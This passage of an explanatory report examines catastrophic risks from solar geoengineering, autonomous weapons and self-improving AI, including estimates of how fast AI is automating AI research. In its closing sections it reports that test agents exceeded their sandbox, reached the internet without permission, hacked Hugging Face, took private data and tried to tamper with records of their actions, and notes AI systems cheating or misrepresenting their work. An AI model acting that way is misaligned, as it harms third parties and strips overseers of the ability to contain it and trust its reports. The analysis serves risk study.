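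Tang and Kemp object that governments often fail to do what is cheap and obviously sensible. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an extra three billion vaccine doses would have cost at most $120 billion and brought benefits of $17.4 trillion, yet production still fell short. Parker and Irvine themselves mention the poor flood defences of New Orleans and Fukushima. Their calculation also shows only that countries could afford spraying after a disaster, not that they would still have working airfields, fuel and crews.

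A severe solar storm, for example, could disable aircraft, satellites and power grids in many countries at once. Tang and Kemp cite estimates of its probability over the next decade or so ranging from 0.46% to 20.3%. At those rates, the chance over a 50-year programme would be between 2% and 68%. They also cite a model-based estimate of the risk of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia of 0.9% a year, or 36% over 50 years. Not every such disaster would stop the spraying for long, but one is more likely to happen during a programme that must run for decades.

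The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Parker and Irvine concede that backup aircraft would not help if a global catastrophe disabled every country able to use them, while the worst outcome Tang and Kemp describe would require both such a catastrophe and a large programme, as they acknowledge. Tang and Kemp rank this dormant danger above the other three they examined, which were direct ecological damage, the triggering or worsening of other disasters, and strain on systems such as farming and health. They think a small, well-coordinated programme would carry negligible risk, but they expect governments to turn to spraying when the world is very hot and badly divided.

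### Compared with what?

A government would have to weigh these risks against those of unchecked warming. Ifri's *Solar Radiation Management* cites a United Nations forecast that warming could peak between 2.2°C and 3.6°C this century. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, points out that in some hotter scenarios much of the world's land would at times be too hot and humid for people to survive without air conditioning.

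*Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality* (Harding, Vecchi and colleagues, 2024) compared deaths from heat and cold in a simulated world 2.5°C warmer than before industrialisation with those in the same world under slightly dimmer sunlight. The researchers estimated deaths in 24,378 regions using records from 40 countries of how death rates vary with temperature, and allowed for people growing richer and adapting to the new climate.

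Each degree of cooling would prevent about 400,000 deaths a year in 2080, 13 times the roughly 30,000 deaths a year expected from air pollution and ultraviolet light. For each degree of cooling, the yearly death rate would fall by 4 per 100,000 people in Delhi but rise by 14 in Boston, where cold is the greater danger. About 65% of the world's people would live in places where the death rate fell.

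The ratio of 13 to 1 is much less certain than it looks. The 90% interval for the effect of cooling runs from 2.7 million fewer deaths a year to 1.2 million more. Harding and colleagues find only a 61% probability that the benefits exceed the direct harms, and their comparison leaves out failed harvests, war and termination shock.

The benefit would probably be greater in a hotter world. In an earlier draft, Keith and Harding compared spraying with a high-emissions future and found about 157 fewer deaths per 100,000 people a year by the end of the century. The later study's main result, for 2.2°C of cooling in a more moderate future, was 8 fewer deaths per 100,000. The draft used a different climate model, so the extra heat doesn't explain all of the difference.

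An invented example shows why it matters so much how hot the world is to begin with. Suppose a programme cools the Earth by 1°C for 50 years. The cooling prevents 600,000 deaths a year in a hot world and 100,000 in a mild one. Pollution and ozone loss from the programme kill 30,000 people a year in either world. There is also a 10% chance that a disaster stops the programme for good, causing rapid warming that kills 100 million people who would have survived the disaster.

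| Expected deaths over 50 years | Hot world | Mild world |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented by cooling | 30 million | 5 million |
| Caused by pollution and ozone loss | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Caused by a sudden stop (10% × 100 million) | 10 million | 10 million |
| Net effect of the programme | 18.5 million fewer | 6.5 million more |

The same programme lowers the total risk in the hot world but raises it in the mild one. A sudden stop might kill more people in the hot world, but it would have to kill 285 million to cancel the benefit. If backup aircraft cut the chance of a permanent stop from 10% to 2%, the programme would save a net 1.5 million lives even in the mild world. The dispute over whether anyone could restart the spraying therefore matters most when the case for spraying is weak.

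Baum and colleagues apply a stricter test and count only the permanent destruction of advanced civilisation. On that test, a programme is worthwhile if

P(unchecked warming destroys civilisation) > P(a double catastrophe destroys it).

If civilisation would survive unchecked warming, the programme fails, however many lives it would save. They accept that this could mean asking people to endure great harm to protect humanity's existence. Baum regards this choice as one case of a wider dilemma about technologies that have large benefits but could be catastrophic.

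Both calculations treat future emissions as fixed. If cheap cooling weakened the effort to cut emissions, the programme would have to grow and a sudden stop would become more dangerous. But fear of a sudden stop could push governments to cut emissions faster, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

### Research, private money and bans

In December 2024 the European Commission's scientific advisers, drawing on a review by European science academies, recommended that the EU ban the use of these methods for now. In November 2025 the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, concluded that reflecting sunlight could lower global temperatures but could not replace emissions cuts. It also concluded that badly coordinated use could make the climate worse in some regions.

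Research is still on a small scale. *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, by POST, the British Parliament's science office, puts worldwide funding from 2007 to 2025 at about $340 million, half of it public. The British government opposes deployment, but ARIA, a funding body it sponsors, is paying for five small outdoor experiments.

Small outdoor experiments release at most a ton of material, and some release none. Cooling the planet by 0.6 to 1°C would take around 12 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, according to Geo News, so the experiments pose almost no danger to the climate. They can show how droplets form and spread, but they are too small to show what a full programme would do to the monsoon. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo is a better guide to that, but it was a single burst, while a full programme would involve decades of spraying.

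Public opposition has stopped some trials. LatestLY reports that two experiments releasing small amounts of particles have gone ahead since 2008, in Russia and Britain, while universities cancelled others in Britain and Sweden after protests. Private companies have also entered the field. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American firm, has raised $60 million from investors. Make Sunsets, in California, says it has released 213 balloons of sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" for them, though the amounts are far too small to produce measurable cooling.

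Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that researchers, campaigners and funders discussed climate engineering in private in Iceland. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) gives European officials four scenarios set in 2036 to test whether their rules would work if they had to decide about spraying.

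Few rules currently cover climate engineering research. According to POST, no binding international agreement deals specifically with it, though general laws on pollution or aviation may apply to particular experiments. Mexico announced a ban after Make Sunsets launched balloons there, and Tennessee and Florida have passed bans. But each ban covers only releases within its own territory, and stratospheric winds would carry in particles released elsewhere.

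## How much harm could autonomous weapons do?

Armies already own weapons that can choose their own targets, whereas nobody has yet deliberately cooled the planet. It is hard to establish how often armies have let these weapons choose targets, because a strike by an autonomous drone can look the same as one by a remotely piloted drone.

### Degrees of autonomy

The pilot of a remote-controlled drone watches its video, chooses the target and steers until impact. With automatic terminal guidance, the pilot still chooses the target, but software locks onto it and steers the last part of the flight, even if jamming cuts the radio link. An autonomous weapon selects the target itself. Its user decides where to send it and what kinds of object it should attack. But according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the user may not know exactly what it will hit,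 or when and where.

An autonomous weapon need not contain AI. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, mention Second World War torpedoes that homed in on sound and the automatic guns that dozens of countries use to protect their warships from missiles. A 2017 survey they cite found 49 deployed weapon systems that could engage targets without an operator. Identifying a missile is fairly easy, since few harmless things approach a warship at that speed, but telling a soldier from a farmer is much harder.

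AI can also influence a strike without controlling a weapon. The Israeli army used it to compile lists of targets in Gaza, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026). Such a system is not an autonomous weapon if people order the strikes, but someone who approves a long list in a hurry may add little judgement of their own.

### The evidence from Ukraine and Libya

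Russia and Ukraine both fly small drones in enormous numbers. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that armies have so far used machine vision on a large scale only for terminal guidance, which steers a drone in the last part of its flight. But both countries are testing drones that choose their own targets, Russia around the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and Ukraine in occupied Crimea.

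On 6 July 2026, Russian drones hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that these were the first civilian deaths Ukraine had documented from this type of drone. Ukrainian investigators said the drones had cameras but no antennas and sent no radio signals. The drones carried small Nvidia computers costing a few hundred dollars. An operator had apparently programmed them to fly to the petrol station, where the software would look for a target, such as a propane tank.

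The missing antennas suggest nobody was steering the drone, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need an antenna either. The computer code is stronger evidence, as the investigators said it showed the kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise. All of this evidence comes from one side in the war. The reporters saw two similar drones but, according to Meduza, their article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Even if the Ukrainian account is right, a person chose the petrol station, and the drone chose only what to hit there.

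The evidence from an earlier case, in Libya, is weaker. In 2020, drones attacked retreating fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. A UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that the weapons used included the Turkish-made Kargu-2, programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Adevărul's *„Roboţii ucigaşi”, motiv de ceartă între ţările din ONU*, based on a Reuters report, said only that the first autonomous drone attack may have taken place there. The panel did not say how it knew which mode the drones were in, or whether they had killed anyone. The manufacturer said that an operator must approve each attack. The panel's report is therefore reasonable evidence that a weapon capable of autonomy was in Libya, but poor evidence that it chose its own targets.

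### Mistaken attacks

An accurate system can still choose mostly wrong targets if real ones are rare. Suppose a drone searches an area with 10 military trucks and 1,000 civilian ones. Its software recognises 95% of the military trucks and mistakes 2% of the civilian ones for military trucks. It classifies about 98% of all the trucks correctly, but it picks out 20 civilian trucks and only 9 or 10 military ones.

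Older air defence systems have already killed people through such errors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries mistook two allied aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Crews were supervising the batteries, but this did not prevent the mistakes.

A software error can recur in every drone that runs the same program, while a human pilot's error usually affects one strike. Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, adds that a drone that loses its target could fly on or lie in wait, like a mobile landmine. Simple limits would help, such as switching the drone off after ten hours or confining it to a set area. Without them, a fault could plausibly kill hundreds or thousands of people before commanders withdrew the weapon. It would probably kill millions only if it started a larger war.

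### Could a few people kill a million?

Remotely piloted drones need pilots, which limits how many a small group can use at once. Autonomy removes that limit. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which terrorists send swarms of tiny explosive drones to kill students.

Maas and colleagues cite an estimate by the institute's Anthony Aguirre of what such an attack might cost. If each drone costs $100 and half of them kill one person each, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones, which would cost $20 million. Doubling that to cover delivery gives $40 million.

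The same method works for a million deaths, which is where Maas and colleagues set their threshold for a global catastrophe. They require the deaths to occur within a few years and across several regions. This is a tenth of the 10 million deaths in the lower threshold used for the other technologies. The number of drones needed is

1,000,000 / (share of drones that each kill one person).

Small attack drones in Ukraine typically cost about $400 or more, so the table gives the cost at $400 per drone as well as at Aguirre's $100. Both figures include his doubling of the cost to cover delivery.

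| Share of drones that kill someone | Drones needed | Cost at $100 each | Cost at $400 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 million | $0.4 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 10% | 10 million | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| 1% | 100 million | $20 billion | $80 billion |
| 0.1% | 1 billion | $200 billion | $800 billion |

Maas and colleagues doubted that anyone could obtain enough drones in the next decade or so. They cited a 2019 forecast that the world would buy 2,000 military attack drones in ten years, though they noted that civilian factories made far more drones. The war in Ukraine has made that forecast out of date. Ukraine alone planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, and at that rate it would buy 10 million in a little over two years. A large state could now afford the weapons in the first two rows.

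The success rate is harder to judge. RUSI, a British defence institute, reported in 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, and those that arrive often wound people or hit vehicles. Civilians have weaker defences than soldiers, but after the first attacks they would stay indoors.

Delivery is a bigger obstacle, because small drones have a short range. In June 2025 Ukraine hid 117 drones in lorries and launched them at Russian airbases, an attack it said took 18 months to prepare. Launching two million drones would take about 17,000 operations of that size. Maas and colleagues think terrorists could hardly prepare a global attack without someone noticing. A small group might kill hundreds or thousands of people, but killing a million would almost certainly require a state.

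States have other ways to kill on that scale. Maas and colleagues put the cost of an American B61 nuclear bomb at $4.9 million, not counting the aircraft that drops it. Drones appeal more to a government that cannot get enriched uranium. They could also carry chemical or biological weapons, and the death toll would then depend mainly on the weapon. Autonomous drones could also attack nuclear plants or a climate engineering programme, but remotely piloted drones could probably do so just as well.

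### Turchin's four conditions

Turchin, writing in about 2018, considered a much larger disaster, in which drones kill all or almost all of humanity. He thought this possible only if general AI arrived late, drones became extremely cheap, defences lagged behind, and governments built huge swarms as strategic weapons that could kill civilians.

Turchin's first condition assumes that superintelligent AI arrives at least several years after someone has fitted software as good as a self-driving car's into a small drone, because if it came first, it would be a greater danger than the drones. The Zaporizhzhia drones suggest that software for simple target recognition already fits, but finding a propane tank at a known site is much easier than hunting people through a city. Forecasters would have to judge whether general AI will arrive before drones can do that.

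Drones are far too expensive for anyone to cause human extinction with them. Turchin assumes that a superpower would spend at most $100 billion, which allows $10 per drone with one drone for each of 10 billion people. His abstract sets the limit at $1. He estimates that making a thousand times as many drones would cut the price of each sevenfold. At that rate, cutting the price from $400 to $10 would take nearly 500,000 times as much production, so manufacturers would need a much smaller and simpler drone, not just larger factories. As the table shows, killing a million people would not require $1 drones.

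Turchin's claim that defences lag behind is more convincing for civilians than for armies. Soldiers in Ukraine use jamming, nets, guns and other drones, and most attacking drones fail. But jamming doesn't stop a drone that has no radio link, and no country could protect all its people with nets and guns.

Governments now mass-produce drones, mainly to attack soldiers, vehicles, airfields and infrastructure. But UN investigators found in 2025 that Russian drone pilots had deliberately hunted civilians around the city of Kherson, killing almost 150 in less than a year. Those drones had human pilots, and the death toll was thousands of times smaller than a million, but the campaign shows that an army may be willing to use drones to hunt civilians.

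Turchin guesses that drones have about a 1% chance of causing extinction, but he gives no period or calculation. He thinks they are much more likely to contribute to the collapse of civilisation during a world war. Maas and colleagues also consider a direct catastrophe unlikely in the near future, and see a significantly greater danger in the effect of military AI on nuclear war.

### Fighting that outruns its commanders

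Escalation could begin when two automated forces respond to each other. If each side's drones answered an attack within ten seconds by sending 50% more drones, a clash that began with two drones would involve more than 1,300 after 16 rounds. That would take less than three minutes, and the commanders might still be trying to find out who fired first.

Real forces would run out of drones, and a sensible army would require approval for large attacks. No war has begun in this way, and the closest evidence comes from financial markets and a war game. In May 2010, automated trading helped cause American share prices to plunge and recover within about half an hour. Stock exchanges can halt trading for everyone, but hostile armies have no shared way to stop their weapons. In a war game run by the American research organisation RAND and published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation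 that the players had not intended.

Unmanned weapons and aircraft can also make restraint easier. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to losing an unmanned aircraft. He would probably have found it harder to call off the strike if a pilot had died.

Maas and colleagues distinguish several paths to nuclear escalation. A government may escalate intentionally because it believes striking first gives it an advantage, or inadvertently because it acts on false information. A third party may provoke two rivals into war, for instance by hacking one side's command system. Human and machine failures may also combine to cause a launch that nobody properly decided on. Autonomous drones could make provocation easier because, as Turchin points out, an attacker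 can use them anonymously or make it look as though another country sent them.

### AI in nuclear command and warning

Nuclear command systems include the satellites and radars that detect an attack, the people who interpret the warnings, and the links that carry a launch order. The most alarming idea is to let software give the order. The Soviet Union came close with Perimeter, which still involved a few human operators. Once switched on in a crisis, it could launch Soviet missiles semi-automatically if it detected a nuclear attack and lost contact with the Kremlin. Maas and colleagues found that few states now seem interested in automating the decision, and that senior American defence officials say a human will always take part.

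AI could raise the risk of nuclear war without controlling any missiles. It might give leaders less time to decide, misread intelligence, or help an enemy break into command computers. Even a rumour that a rival's AI could find hidden missiles might tempt a government to launch its own before they were destroyed.

False alarms are the best-documented danger. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve far more and told his superiors that the alarm was false. He was right; the system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. An officer who had learned to trust a usually reliable AI system might not have overruled it, though a better system might have avoided the mistake.

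A small change in the chance of nuclear war can outweigh a much more visible danger from drones. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the target countries. Suppose that a war killing 300 million has a 1% chance of happening each year, and that AI raises this to 1.1%. The added expected loss is

0.1% × 300 million = 300,000 deaths a year.

If a swarm attack would kill 100,000 people and had the same 1% chance of happening each year, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year. These probabilities are invented, and if AI instead lowered the chance of war to 0.9%, it would save an expected 300,000 lives a year. Maas and colleagues make a good case for keeping AI away from launch decisions, but their scenarios are hypothetical, so they can't show how much military AI as a whole raises the risk.

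### Could these weapons save civilians?

The United States has argued that autonomous weapons could be more precise than existing ones. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger or exhaustion, and often fire because they could be killed if they wait. A machine doesn't need to protect itself, he says, so its makers could program it to hold fire until it has identified a threat.

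Critics reply that precision helps only if the weapon has chosen the right target. Under the laws of war, an attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Whether a strike is proportionate depends on the target's military value and who else is nearby, and both can change within minutes. According to A News, the UN human rights office doubts that machines can make such assessments and asks who would be accountable for a wrongful attack.

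Attacks that are cheaper and safer for the attacker may also become more frequent. If autonomy halved the number of civilian deaths per strike but armies carried out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths would rise by 50%. Arkin's argument is strongest for narrow tasks, such as attacking tanks in an empty area, and weakest in a city where fighters wear ordinary clothes. Settling the matter would take figures on civilian deaths per strike with and without autonomy, which armies do not publish.

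### Two more years of talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that 42 countries said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate based on the draft. A year later the number had reached 76.

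The experts finished in September 2026, when nearly 130 countries accepted a text defining the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the text's statement that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes that weakened the draft. The final version leaves out design and development, and references to whether a weapon is predictable and reliable.

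The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that countries agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) says the experts may recommend that it become a binding protocol. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, says that Russia obstructed tighter limits and that the United States also opposed binding rules.

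The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, proposes to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the rest. Such rules would deal mainly with mistaken and unlawful attacks. The September text covers only the law that governs conduct in war, so it would do little about escalation between armies or errors in nuclear warning systems.

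Supporters could also negotiate outside the convention, as campaigners against landmines did in the 1990s. The resulting 1997 treaty banned landmines designed to kill people, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons reached this way might discourage their use and sale, but it could not bind countries that stayed out.

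## How dangerous are self-improving AI systems?

Unlike an autonomous weapon, an AI system that does research is not designed to hurt anyone. People who fear such a system therefore have to explain how writing code and running experiments could lead it to kill people. The evidence is much better for the early steps of their explanation than for the later ones.

The British mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing to break German codes, set out the first step of the argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so the machine could design a better one. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them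 how to keep it under control.

### Five claims

The argument that self-improving AI could lead to human extinction now runs as follows.

1. AI systems can do the research that improves AI.
2. The gains feed back. Better systems do better research, so progress speeds up.
3. The systems' abilities grow faster than people's means of controlling them.
4. Some of the systems pursue goals that conflict with human survival.
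5. Those systems can act on their goals even when people try to stop them.

Good argued for the first claim and thought that the second followed from it. This route ends in extinction only if all five claims are true. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance of all five at 33%, while someone who gives each a 50% chance should put it at 3%. Moderate disagreement about each claim can therefore lead to a tenfold disagreement about the chance of extinction by this route.

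But AI could also outgrow human control after decades of steady progress, without an intelligence explosion. Doubts about the feedback should therefore lower estimates of the risk less than this arithmetic suggests. If the feedback is weak, people mainly gain more time to prepare.

### How much AI research AI already does

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) bring together much of the evidence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, wrote the paper with others, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies.

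At Anthropic, AI systems wrote a few percent of the approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. They completed 1% of research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its systems can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. In 2023, the best systems could do only tasks that took people seconds.

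These are the companies' own figures, and some make the systems look more capable than they are. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. The company also used its own models to judge how much research those models were leading. At OpenAI, people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Chan and colleagues add that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish, and that AI systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work.

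In one recent experiment, an automated system slightly improved a language model's test scores over four rounds of training. UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement* reports that Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, replied that programs have improved themselves through feedback for decades. He thinks it is far harder to build a system that does its own research, develops its own training and hardware, and tests the results in the real world.

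His point is a good reason not to read too much into small experiments, but it is a weaker objection to the company figures, which describe everyday work on the most advanced models. Those figures strongly support the claim that AI can do much of AI research, but not yet that it can do all of it. The work people still do may include choosing which ideas are worth testing, which could be the hardest part to automate.

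### A model of the feedback

Good's claim that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion was too strong. Better machines might do better research and still make slower progress, because the easy discoveries come first. A simple model shows how the two effects compete.

Let capability mean the amount of research that software can do on a fixed set of chips. Each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the work done so far, yields r doublings of capability. To double capability once, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. But if AI does all the research, it works twice as fast after each doubling. Each doubling therefore takes

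2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is 1.2, this comes to about 0.89, and progress speeds up. If r is 0.7, it comes to about 1.35, and progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting better. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) |
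|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 14.5 years | 53 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 19 days | 3.4 years |

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that, at those values, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. That is much faster than in the table, partly because progress is already faster than the table assumes. Recent estimates for the whole process of building a model suggest that software efficiency grows by a factor of 3.5 to 10 each year, doubling every three and a half to seven months. A shorter first doubling shortens all the other times in proportion.

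The estimates of r come from limited historical data, and in the model progress slows down if r is 0.7 but explodes if it is 1.2. The model also assumes that r never changes and that only research effort limits progress, though in practice several other things could.

- Computing power: researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips. If the experiments must grow in step with the largest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot cause an explosion. Nobody knows whether they must.
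- Data: after 2028, the supply of text on the internet will probably grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Systems can generate their own practice material in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but this is harder in biology.
- Work that AI can't do: if people must still do 10% of the work at their old speed, research as a whole can go at most ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest.
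- Time: training a leading model can take three months or more.

The time needed to train each generation strongly affects how fast capability can grow. In the simple model, when r is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a limited period, about nine years for r = 1.2. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that such runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, and that the time each cycle of improvement takes is decisive. Suppose each generation takes three months, and four successive generations are 2, 4, 8 and 16 times as capable as their immediate predecessors. After a year, capability would be 1,024 times higher. Progress would be faster than exponential, yet capability would stay finite at every date. Regulators would still have had only a year to react to that increase.

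### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the loop as it works today, with people still doing much of the research. They multiply three quantities:

- how much software efficiency improves when research effort rises, which they put at about 1;
- how much capability rises when software becomes more efficient, which they put at 6.5 on the scale of a standard index of AI abilities;
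- how much more productive research becomes with each extra point on that index.

If the product is above 1, progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips. For that, the productivity gain per point must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, Cunningham and colleagues estimate the gain at around 9%, which makes the product about 0.6. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger.

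They call this a rough calculation, and it could be wrong in either direction. It relies on engineers' estimates of their own productivity, which people tend to overestimate. It also assumes that research effort has grown threefold a year, although OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort has grown faster than assumed, each unit of it has achieved less, and the loop is weaker than estimated. But the 9% figure is an average over the period since companies introduced coding agents, and the newest systems may help much more.

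*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys experiments with systems that modify themselves. It reports that some systems keep useful changes and a few get better at making the next change, but no study has shown that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

### Anthropic's pace of progress

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Less than two months later, an outside review came much closer to finding one. METR, a California non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main result, which is that the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

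The two findings conflict less than they appear to. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an Anthropic document from six weeks earlier had already put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. METR also had scores for unreleased models, and thezvi accepts that the released models alone could support the view that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. The later figure is therefore better evidence, though a speed-up of 1.5 times still fits the data.

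METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the cause. People were still directing the work. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but progress did not become 12 times as fast. If AI made half the work 12 times as fast and the other half no faster, the work as a whole would go about 1.8 times as fast, so both figures could be right. The employees may also have exaggerated. METR (2026) had warned in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, that such surveys provide little evidence.

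Outsiders can't properly check METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes checking harder, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. The AI Futures Project did not wait for that analysis before stating, in the title of a November update listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), that the intelligence explosion now looks likely to happen in 2027.

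METR's finding shows that AI is speeding up AI research, but a faster pace does not by itself amount to an explosion. If AI tools doubled researchers' speed once and then improved no further, every advance would arrive in half the time, but progress would not keep accelerating. For the loop to sustain itself, each new generation of models would have to add at least as much speed as the one before, and one year of data is too little to tell whether this is happening. METR said it saw no significant bottlenecks ahead, but the analysis of bottlenecks is among the parts that Anthropic removed.

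### Could language models get that far?

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks this approach will stall. Large language models, the type of AI behind today's research agents, learn mainly from text, and LeCun argues that they don't understand the physical world well enough to predict the effects of their actions. According to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), he calls them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that such systems fail unpredictably in situations unlike their training data. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he disputes the claim that GPT-6 Astra has reached general intelligence.

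Both men mainly deny that the systems are broadly intelligent, but AI research may not require broad intelligence. A computer can quickly check whether a change makes a program faster or a model cheaper to train, so a system can learn to make such changes through trial and error without much common sense. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this possibility by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which matter in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones lag.

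If LeCun and Marcus are right, the likely result is a burst of progress that runs out. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could happen. If a program already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, even a brilliant researcher can only double its speed. The systems would become superb programmers but remain poor at medicine or military planning. This is a serious reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion would produce machines able to overpower humanity. It is less reassuring about computer attacks, which depend on the skills that would improve. Faster research might also lead to the new methods that LeCun thinks are missing.

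### The Hugging Face incident

The third claim is that people will lose the ability to control these systems. The best evidence so far comes from an accident in July 2026.

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues report that the agents instead set up a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They obtained private information there and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions.

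Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk (2026) investigated the attack for the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the company's account. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July.

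The incident shows that AI agents can take harmful actions that nobody authorised, cooperate in large numbers and get past the barriers meant to contain them, and that a leading company can fail to notice for a week. The incident was not unique. Later in July, the Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly.

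The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, and they went after a target outside the test. They appear to have been pursuing a good score, not power or survival. Nobody has reported physical injuries, and OpenAI contained the agents once it knew what had happened. The attack also did not depend on self-improvement, so it provides little evidence about whether an intelligence explosion is coming. It does suggest that a much more capable system might cause serious damage while pursuing an ordinary goal.

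### Control when people no longer do the research

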